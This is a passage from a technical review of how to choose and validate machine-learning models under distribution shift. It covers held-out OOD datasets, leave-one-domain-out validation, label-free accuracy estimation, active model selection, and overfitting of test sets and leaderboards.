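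However, a varied pool of models does not guarantee a shared component. Boglioni and colleagues' seven models also differ in family and size. Rank correlations calculated from their average scores after training on 128 SNLI examples are 0.86 between MNLI and RTE but −0.18 between MNLI and PAWS. All three OLMo2 models beat all four OPT models on PAWS, but two of the three did worse than every OPT model on MNLI. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and these correlations do not control for ID accuracy, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole disagreement between the studies to checkpoints.

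The test sets also differed. In PACS and SVIRO, the held-out data and the target both differ from the training data in the same way, by artistic style in PACS and by car in SVIRO. HANS, ANLI and PAWS each contain examples designed to defeat particular shortcuts, and a model can avoid one shortcut while relying on another. Wenzel and colleagues also averaged accuracy over several held-out datasets, whereas Boglioni and colleagues compared single ones.

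There is therefore better evidence for using held-out data to choose between different pretrained models than to decide when to stop fine-tuning one. Wenzel and colleagues also used single runs, so their results don't show how well held-out data can separate models that differ only by seed.

### Which shifts predict which

Even in a varied pool, a held-out set is useful only if it exposes the weaknesses that matter on the target. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* for question answering, where a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. Earlier research had identified several shortcuts that such models use, meaning rules that often work but do not require understanding the question. For example, a model may choose words near words from the question, or an answer of a typical length.

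They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a widely used collection of questions about passages. For each of five shortcuts, they split the SQuAD validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. A large fall means the model relies on the shortcut. They then ranked the models by average reliance and compared this ranking with the rankings from five OOD datasets.

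The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A value of 0.70 means about 85% of pairs are in the same order.

| Ranking by accuracy on | Correlation with ranking by low reliance on shortcuts |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
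| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |
| Average ranking | 0.76 |

Ten models make 45 pairs, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.81 is only two or three pairs. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are much further from the rest. A developer who used NaturalQuestions to pick a model would have chosen T5-Large, whose accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% when the shortcuts did not work. The model that relied least on the shortcuts, a version of ELECTRA-Large, lost 3.61%.

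An OOD dataset might fail to expose a shortcut because the shortcut works there too. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same type of model on each OOD dataset and found that every model learned some of the SQuAD shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA was still the best dataset for ranking models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format also matters. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so these tests may partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar layout.

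Their comparison slightly favours ID accuracy, because they measured reliance on shortcuts with the same SQuAD questions. It also covers reliance on five known shortcuts rather than accuracy on a target shift. A dataset that doesn't reveal this reliance could still predict accuracy on a target where the shortcuts still work.

For images, superficial resemblance to the target seems to be a poor guide for choosing held-out data. Naganuma and colleagues measured the accuracy of 100 pretrained models on four variants of ImageNet before fine-tuning, and compared it with their accuracy on an unseen domain after fine-tuning. In three of the four main datasets, the unseen domain was art or clip art, which the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R resemble. Models with better scores on any of the variants tended to do better on the unseen domains. But among the best models, further gains on ImageNet-R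 and ImageNet-A brought smaller and smaller improvements, while gains on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Real, which has corrected labels for the original test images, continued to bring substantial ones.

These last two sets are the closest to the ordinary ImageNet test, so they probably predict well for the same reasons that ImageNet accuracy does. The result also fits Wenzel and colleagues' finding that shifted versions of ImageNet added little to ordinary ImageNet accuracy as a predictor.

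Some weaknesses appeared only after fine-tuning. EfficientNets, whose designers used an automated search to maximise validation accuracy, were less accurate on the unseen domains than other models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Some ResNets trained with newer recipes had the same problem. On the ImageNet variants, however, both groups performed as their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted. Naganuma and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to ImageNet. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested only the pretrained models would have missed the problem, which is a reason to run held-out tests on the fine-tuned version.

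Methods for reducing reliance on spurious features can also rank differently from one dataset to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods, using accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by a similar amount on both datasets, so a ceiling effect on one of them does not explain the disagreement. The methods were retrained on each dataset, so the comparison does not test one fixed model under several shifts. But a developer who chooses a method because it succeeded on someone else's shifted data may likewise find that it does poorly on their own.

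Bell and colleagues propose a way to judge how similar two datasets are. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. Their measure $K$ compares how well the two models predict the labels $Y$ of images $X$ in the worst-performing group:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

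A high $K$ means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. Waterbirds scores 1.32 and NICO++ −0.47. For most of the benchmarks tested, the larger the difference in $K$, the less agreement there was about which methods are best. The measure could help a developer who already has labelled data from the target, including group labels, but it can't identify a suitable held-out set when the target data don't exist yet.

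### Held-out data that have already guided choices

Developers collect held-out data to choose between models, so the fourth premise concerns earlier choices. Each choice favours models that fit the peculiarities of the held-out set ($u_h$ in the formula), and those peculiarities do not carry over to the target.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe an extreme case. VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures, rearranges an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, it tends to be rare in the test. The benchmark has no official validation set, and most researchers tuned their methods on its OOD test set. Many of the methods also exploited the reversal, either by design or because tuning on the test set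 favored methods that did.

To show how much this could raise scores, Teney, Kafle and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture. It identifies the question type from the first few words and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rarer in training. The program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions with numerical answers, while the best published methods in their comparison had reached 72.8% and 31.1%. On questions held out from the training set, the program scored only 55.4% and 11.1%, while an ordinary model scored 79.5% and 49.6%.

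The program relied on knowledge of how the test data differed from the training data, and it would fail on any shift that did not reverse the answers in the same way. Teney, Kafle and colleagues argue that tuning on an OOD test set is riskier than tuning on an ID one, because the best settings for the shifted data may be very different from those for the training distribution. They recommend test sets with several types and degrees of shift, so that a single trick would improve scores less.

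### How much of the advantage comes from averaging

Wenzel and colleagues compared accuracy on one ID dataset with average accuracy on several held-out ones: eight in SVIRO, four in DomainNet and two in each of the other four tasks. Some of the advantage of held-out data may therefore come from using more datasets, because averaging reduces the effect of each dataset's peculiarities and of the sampling error in each score.

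The simple model from the start of this section gives an estimate. If the residuals on any two shifts have a correlation of $r$, the mean residual over $n$ held-out shifts has a correlation with the target residual of

$$r_n = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

When $r$ is 0.30, averaging two datasets raises the correlation to 0.37, four to 0.44 and eight to 0.48. Weighting Wenzel and colleagues' six tasks equally would give an average of 0.40, and averaging would account for a quarter of that. But if $r$ is zero, $r_n$ is zero for any number of datasets, because averaging can only strengthen a shared component that already exists.

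Some real datasets are more closely related than others, and including a poorly chosen one can make an average worse. Štefánik and colleagues' published scores for the ten question-answering models allow a small test of this. In the next table, each OOD dataset is the target in turn, and the other four are the held-out data. The figures are Spearman correlations calculated from those scores, without adjusting for ID accuracy.

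| Target | ID accuracy | A single held-out dataset, on average | Mean of all four | Best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.99 (AdversarialQA) |
| AdversarialQA | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.99 (TriviaQA) |
| NewsQA | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 (AdversarialQA) |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.35 (TriviaQA) |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.27 (NewsQA) |

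Averaging helped a little, raising the typical correlation from 0.41 to 0.48, but ID accuracy did better than the four-dataset mean for every target. This is the opposite of Wenzel and colleagues' result. Ten models are too few to settle the question, and the best single dataset in the table looks better than it should because it was chosen after the results were known. Still, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA predict each other almost perfectly, and adding SearchQA and NaturalQuestions to either of them makes the prediction worse. A plain mean also gives the most weight to the datasets on which models' scores differ most, and NaturalQuestions has the widest spread.

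Bell and colleagues compared two ways to choose a training method, by its average score over benchmarks or by its score on the most similar benchmark. On eight other datasets, the best method on the benchmark with the closest $K$ beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks six times, but the mean gain was only about 0.3 points. When they averaged over only the benchmarks that passed their validity checks, the chosen method was on average about half a point better than the closest-benchmark choice, which did badly on one dataset; that dataset accounted for most of the difference. Leaving out unsuitable benchmarks seems to matter at least as much as finding the most similar one.

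Wenzel and colleagues' existing results could answer the question for images without new training. Their six tasks contain 936 combinations of a fine-tuning dataset, a single held-out dataset and a target. One could calculate the partial correlation between held-out and target accuracy for each combination, then repeat the calculation with averages over two, four and eight held-out datasets where the task has enough of them. The total number of test images should stay the same, so that the effect of variety isn't confused with the effect of a larger sample. If the correlation grew with the number of datasets about as fast as the formula predicts, averaging would explain much of the difference between SVIRO and the smaller tasks. The single-dataset results would also show which shifts predict accuracy on which others, for instance whether sketches predict accuracy on quick drawings better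 than infographics do.

A second experiment would need new models. Researchers could fine-tune one architecture with many random seeds, save checkpoints during training, and calculate the same correlations across seeds and across checkpoints. A developer who has already chosen a pretrained model would learn more from those figures than from a correlation across nine architectures.

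## Choosing a model with held-out domains

After choosing a pretrained model, a developer still has to set the learning rate, training length and other settings. The developer must also decide which labelled domains to train on and which to keep for validation, because a camera site used in training can't measure how well the model performs on new sites.

### Pooled, leave-one-domain-out and oracle validation

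*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose a configuration (a combination of settings). Suppose a developer has labelled photographs from camera sites A, B and C and needs a model for site D.

In pooled validation, the developer sets aside a fifth of the photographs from each of A, B and C, trains one model per configuration on the rest, and chooses the model with the best accuracy on the combined set-aside photographs. This method assumes that D resembles the other sites.

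In leave-one-domain-out validation, the developer trains three models per configuration, one each on sites A and B, A and C, and B and C. The developer measures each model's accuracy on whichever of A, B and C was left out of its training, then averages the three accuracies to score the configuration. The developer then retrains the best configuration on all three sites. A developer who uses this method assumes that all four sites are random draws from one population of sites.

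Oracle validation uses labelled photographs from D itself. It gives a rough idea of how much a better choice of model could improve performance on D, but it is not a fair test of a method meant for unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited its advantage by scoring each configuration on D only once, at the end of training.

Leaving out domains takes more compute. With 20 configurations and three sites, pooled validation takes 20 training runs, while leave-one-domain-out validation takes 60, plus one to retrain the selected configuration on all three sites. Each validation model is also trained on only two sites, so the scores are for slightly different models from the one the developer will use, and the best settings for two sites may not be the best for three.

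### Results from DomainBed and the approach in WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the three rules in DomainBed, a software testbed with seven datasets and nine training methods. For each method and target domain, they drew 20 random configurations and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy on the target domains for ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all training examples.

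| Dataset | Pooled (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Pooled validation did better than leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.2 points on average, but nearly four-fifths of that gap comes from the coloured digits. That dataset has only three domains. With one as the target and another left out, each validation model trains on a single domain and can learn whatever link between colour and label holds there. Without the coloured digits, the average gap shrinks to 0.8 points, though pooled validation still does better for all nine training methods, by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

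The oracle's 5.5-point lead on Terra Incognita means that much better models for new camera sites were available, but neither of the other rules selected them. The selection rule also mattered more than the training method. Under any one rule, no other method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, whereas the average for ordinary training varied by five points across the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

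Koh and colleagues reserve some domains in WILDS for validation alone, so each configuration needs only one training run and they test the same model they validated. For satellite images, they train on years before 2013, validate on 2013 to 2015 and test on 2016 onwards. However, the model never trains on the reserved domains. This matters little when 243 of 323 cameras remain for training, but the tissue slides come from only five hospitals, so reserving one for validation and one for testing leaves three.

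### High correlations and near-equal models

A validation score can rank a wide pool of models well and still be nearly useless for choosing among the best few. Suppose each model's validation score equals its target accuracy plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores will then put two models in the right order 96% of the time if their target accuracies are 5 points apart, but only 57% of the time if they are half a point apart. Most pairs in a wide pool are far apart, so validation scores correlate strongly with target accuracy even though using them to choose between the top models is only slightly better than chance.

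*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) measured both. The candidates were 64 configurations of a pretrained ResNet-18, with different learning rates, regularisation and similar settings. Zaveri scored every configuration on the target for eight tasks, four each from VLCS and OfficeHome. Regret in the table is the gap in target accuracy between the chosen configuration and the best of the 64.

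| Validation score | Rank correlation with target accuracy | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-domain-out, average | 0.82 | 2.06 |
| Leave-one-domain-out, average minus standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.16 |

The average leave-one-domain-out score had a higher correlation than the version that subtracts the standard deviation, but the configurations it selected scored almost a point lower. The correlations varied by dataset. On OfficeHome, both leave-one-domain-out scores ranked the configurations better than pooled validation (0.98 and 0.97 against 0.94), while on VLCS they ranked them worse (0.67 and 0.52 against 0.81).

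The same difficulty arises within a single training run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, took checkpoints whose accuracy on the training domains was within half a point of the best and chose the one with the most reliable probabilities on those domains. Over 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, this changed target accuracy by an average of +0.21 points (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). It did improve the models' probabilities on the target, so checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in other useful ways.

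Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the training domains can pick the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target. If two checkpoints give different answers for some image, a target could consist of that image alone, labelled to make either checkpoint the more accurate one. A rule can therefore succeed only if the target is related to the training domains.

### A rule frozen before testing

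Zaveri used the results from VLCS and OfficeHome to design a rule that combines both kinds of validation. It first keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled scores. It then takes the one with the highest value of

$$R = \bar{A} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}(A_e - \bar{A})^2}$$

where $A_e$ is the accuracy on training domain $e$ when the model has not trained on it, $\bar{A}$ is the average over the $m$ training domains, and Zaveri averages $R$ over three random seeds. The square root is the standard deviation between domains, so the rule rewards consistency. A configuration that scores 60% on each of three domains has an $R$ of 60, while one that scores 70%, 65% and 54% has a higher average but an $R$ of only 56.3.

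Researchers can easily design a rule that works on the datasets they designed it with. Zaveri therefore fixed every detail of the rule before training any model on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, then compared it with plain pooled validation on the two datasets' 14 target domains. Zaveri retrained each chosen configuration with five seeds and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

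| Dataset | Targets | Wins | Losses | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.444 |
| SVIRO | 10 | 3 | 7 | −0.251 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | 5 | 9 | +0.097 |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points. Giving each of the 14 targets equal weight changes the average from positive to about −0.05. Results for single targets ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. The new choice had a higher $R$ than the pooled choice for all 14 targets, but it performed better on only five of them.

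The experiment does not justify the extra validation, which added 4,896 training runs to the 2,688 that pooled validation needed. It also does not show that the two rules are equally good, because the interval includes a gain of almost a point. The value of held-out domains in general remains unsettled, because Zaveri used one pretrained network, kept most of its layers fixed and trained for only 200 steps. Leave-one-domain-out scores were also only part of the rule that used them, and there was no separate validation set like the one in WILDS.

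The result is also compatible with Wenzel and colleagues' findings, although their ten tasks include both of Zaveri's test datasets. Unlike their models, Zaveri's candidates shared one pretrained network and, on SVIRO, were trained on nine cars instead of one. The configurations chosen by pooled validation already exceeded 93% accuracy on eight of the ten target cars, so a better selection rule could not have raised accuracy much.

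Other results from Zaveri make a hidden benefit less likely. An earlier experiment scored each configuration by its average and worst accuracy on the left-out domains, weighted equally. Compared with pooled validation, this score lowered target accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS and 0.34 points on product reviews, and only the interval for product reviews excluded zero. After the frozen test, Zaveri compared nine variants of the new rule on all four later datasets, and none did well enough to justify another test. Picking the best variant on three datasets and applying it to the fourth lowered accuracy by an average of 0.43 points.

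Training noise is large compared with these effects. Retraining the same configuration with another seed typically changed its accuracy by 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO.

### When the held-out data favour the wrong model

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of shift, in which a model meets new combinations of familiar properties. A model might train on yellow apples and green bananas, then have to recognise a green apple. They compared choosing checkpoints by accuracy on familiar combinations with choosing them by accuracy on one combination left out of training. They measured both methods against the best test accuracy each model reached at any point in training.

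In-distribution (ID) validation usually picked better checkpoints than validation on the left-out combination. On average, its picks fell 9.26 points short of the best checkpoint chosen using the test data, compared with 9.97 points for the left-out combination. The difference is small, and a single combination is a very narrow sample of the shift. The size of both shortfalls matters more, although choosing the best checkpoint on the test data makes its score optimistic.

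Held-out data can be an even worse guide to choosing a model if they resemble the pretraining data more than the target data. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and text from the web, with 16 images for each ImageNet class. This left no images for validation, so they retrieved related pictures from the web. Accuracy on the retrieved pictures fell during fine-tuning, so the original model scored best on them. Yet several epochs of fine-tuning improved accuracy on both the ID and the OOD test sets.

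Their remedy is to score each checkpoint by the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is how far accuracy on the training images has risen above its lowest value and $b$ is how far accuracy on the retrieved pictures remains above its lowest value. The score is high only if both are fairly high. A checkpoint with $a = 20$ and $b = 1$ scores 1.9, while one with $a = 12$ and $b = 6$ scores 8. This score selected the third epoch, which was close to the best available on both kinds of test. An ecologist with a poorly matched validation set could likewise use that set to check what fine-tuning has damaged, without choosing a model by it alone.

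### More domains or more images

Validation on a few domains is unreliable however many images each one contains. Suppose that the true difference in accuracy between two configurations varies from domain to domain with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that each image adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $D$ held-out domains and $n$ images in each, the average measured difference has a variance of

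$$\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Dn}$$

Adding images reduces only the second term. In Zaveri's results for SVIRO, the differences between the two rules had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across the ten cars. If $\tau$ is about that large, the average over three domains has a standard error of at least 1 point, which is too large to detect a real advantage of half a point. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 46 domains. These figures are rough because some of the 1.7 points comes from training noise.

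Repeating the training runs does not increase the number of targets. Zaveri trained each choice with five seeds, which gives 70 comparisons, but they still cover only 14 targets.

The limit applies to training as well as validation. Another thousand photographs from one camera show the same trees, so a model can't learn from them that the trees are irrelevant to the species. The WILDS tissue dataset has 455,954 image patches from five hospitals, while the camera-trap dataset has fewer than half as many images, but from 323 cameras. The camera-trap data are much better for learning what stays the same between sites and for checking whether a model has learned it. An ecologist who can label 3,000 photographs for validation should therefore usually take 100 from each of 30 sites rather than 1,000 from each of three.

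### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Sometimes a developer has images from the target but no labels for them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this case called average thresholded confidence. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of ID validation images above it equals the model's ID accuracy. The share of target images above that threshold is the estimated target accuracy. For example, if a model has 80% ID accuracy and is more than 0.7 confident on 80% of the validation images, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 65% of photographs from a new site, its estimated accuracy there is 65%.

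Another method trains two models on the same data with different seeds and estimates the error rate on the target by how often they disagree. This estimate is too low when both models make the same mistake. Garg and colleagues compared the methods by their average absolute error, in percentage points.

| Shift | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to natural variants | 0.8 | 6.2 |
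| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Living things, with new kinds in each class | 11.4 | 23.5 |

Thresholded confidence was much more accurate, but it was still off by 11 points when the classes contained kinds of animal missing from training. A model may be confidently wrong about these animals, in which case neither its confidence nor its agreement with a similar model reveals the error.

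Some such failure is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be known only if the labelled training distribution and the unlabelled target images fully determine how labels depend on images in the target. Finding that accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target.

Suppose, for example, that coyotes and foxes are equally common at the training sites, and that 90% of coyote photographs and 30% of fox photographs look grey. A classifier that calls every grey animal a coyote and every other animal a fox is right 80% of the time. At a new site, 84% of the photographs look grey. If this is because coyotes now make up 90% of the animals, and each species looks the same as before, the classifier's accuracy is 88%. If grey photographs have become more common for some other reason, and the chance that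 a grey or non-grey animal is a coyote hasn't changed, its accuracy is 77%. The unlabelled photographs are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which figure is correct.

A developer choosing between models needs estimates that rank them correctly. In ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues' benchmark, thresholded confidence had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.96 on FMoW and 0.98 on RxRx1, but 0.67 on iWildCam, 0.37 on Terra Incognita and 0.05 on a set of chest X-rays from female patients with disease. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence caused the failures on particular groups of people. In a dataset of faces where most blond people are women, for example, models confidently label blond men as not blond. Estimates made without labels are therefore least reliable when a model depends on a spurious feature, which is also when ID accuracy may be misleading.

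### Labelling a few images from the target

A small number of target labels can show which model is best when unlabelled images can't. However, labelling images at random is wasteful if the aim is only to find the best model. If two models give different answers on a tenth of the images, about nine out of ten randomly chosen labels won't help determine which is better.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, describe a method, CODA, that picks the images to label. It starts with every candidate's predictions on the unlabelled target images and treats the combined vote as a provisional answer. From this it estimates how often each model confuses each class with each other class, and hence the probability that each model is the best. For every unlabelled image $x$, it then calculates how much a label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about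 which model is best:

$$\text{gain}(x) = H(P) - \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,H(P^c)$$

Here $P$ is the current set of probabilities, $P^c$ is what they would become if the label were $c$, $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the estimated chance of that label, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An expert labels the image with the largest gain, the method updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image or text tasks. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the cases, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. It beat earlier methods of this type on 18 tasks. If most candidates make the same mistake, the provisional answers could steer CODA toward a worse model, and it may then need more labels to find a good one.

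If an ecologist's new cameras are already running, an afternoon of labelling their images may be more useful than weeks of leave-one-domain-out training. If the cameras are not yet in place, held-out sites are the closest substitute for images from the new site. CODA tends to select images that help distinguish between the models, so their labels give a poor estimate of the selected model's accuracy. Estimating that accuracy requires labelling a random sample of images from the new site. With 400 labels, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

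## Overfitting a test set by selecting on it

A developer who picks the best of many models by test score will usually report too high a score for it, because part of its lead over the others is luck. The size of the error depends on the number of models and test examples. In theory, it also depends on whether the developer used earlier scores to design later models.

### Models fixed in advance

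Suppose a developer settles on $k$ models before testing any of them. For one model and $n$ independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that test accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ models is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If the developer accepts a chance of failure $\delta$, the largest error among the $k$ scores is therefore at most

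$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table gives this bound in percentage points for $\delta = 0.05$.

| Test examples | 1 model | 100 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

With 10,000 test examples, going from one model to a million only about doubles the bound, because $k$ appears inside a logarithm. Having a small test set increases the bound more. The bound also covers rare bad luck, so it is larger than the typical error. In the earlier example of 100 equally good models and 500 photographs, the winner's score was about 3 points too high on average, while the bound allows 9.1 points.

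### Models designed from earlier scores

The formula no longer applies once test scores influence the design of later models, because those models are not independent of the test examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much worse the error can become with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The task has two classes, and the attacker never looks at the data:

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
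2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. Submit a final list that takes the majority vote of the kept lists on each example.

Suppose the organiser scores submissions on 4,000 examples and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists. The kept lists will be right about 50.6% of the time on average, by luck. The vote combines these small advantages and should be right on about 61% of the 4,000 examples, but on only 50% of new ones. For the same number of models fixed in advance, the formula allows an error of only 3.6 points. In general, the attack inflates the score by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, even though only the last submission uses earlier scores.

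Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied the general problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they propose a reusable holdout, which lets analysts do anything with the training data but consult the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what they learn from it. They argue that if a short text can record everything the analysts learned from the held-out data, the analysts cannot have fitted that data very closely.

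The Ladder applies the same idea to a leaderboard. The organiser publishes a submission's error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$, only if it is lower than the lowest published error by more than a margin $\eta$. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old figure. With a margin of one percentage point, the published error can fall only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A list of when it fell, and to what value, therefore contains everything the participants learned from the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt count the possible lists and apply the bound for fixed models to every model that could result. The lowest published error is then accurate to within order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

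This protection depends on each participant having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why test sets stay reliable longer than theory predicts, because researchers who act only on clear improvements over the previous best follow its rule without meaning to.

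### Rebuilt test sets

One way to check for adaptive overfitting is to make a second test set in the same way as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, did this for CIFAR-10, which researchers had used for almost ten years. They drew new images from the same larger collection as the originals and matched the original mix of search keywords, such as the share of stealth bombers among the aeroplanes. They removed near-duplicates of existing images and ran no classifier until they had finished the set of about 2,000 images. All 30 models they tested were less accurate on the new set, most of them by 4 to 10 percentage points.

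In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested more models and added a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
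| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had been overfitting the original test sets, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

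Part of that steepness comes from the accuracy scale, because a model close to 100% has few errors left to correct, so even a large improvement adds little to its score on the original set. On the probit scale that Miller and colleagues used, the slope between the first and last model for each benchmark in the table is about 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for ImageNet. These slopes are weaker evidence that later models have an extra advantage, but they still suggest that little of the improvement is limited to the old test set.

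Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to harder images. They asked online workers which images belonged to each class, then used the share of workers who selected each image to build three ImageNet test sets. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the set with a mean selection rate of 73%, 3.2 points below at 85%, and 2.1 points above at 93%. No developer could have tuned a model on any of the three, so the choice of images alone can change accuracy by 14 points. However, the workers selected the original images only 71% of the time, slightly less often than those in the hardest new set, so the selection rate cannot fully explain the drop.

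The rebuilt sets also don't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and note that doing so would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution.

### Competitions with a second test set

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides something close to that. It divides each test set in two, publishes scores on one part during the competition and ranks the entrants on the other part afterwards. If the division is random, a gap between the two scores can't come from a distribution shift.

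*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of results for more than one hundred competitions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes the study as finding little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier examined one competition in detail, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The top 50 entries generally did slightly worse on the 3,600 public examples than on the 8,400 private ones, whereas overfitting would have made them do better on the public examples. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

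### Why similar models overfit less

The entries in a competition, like the models in a field, often make the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this for 66 ImageNet models. For each of the 2,145 pairs, they calculated the share of images on which both models were right or both were wrong. If two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made mistakes independently, this share would be

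$$\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$$

which averages 0.62 for these models. The actual average was 0.85.

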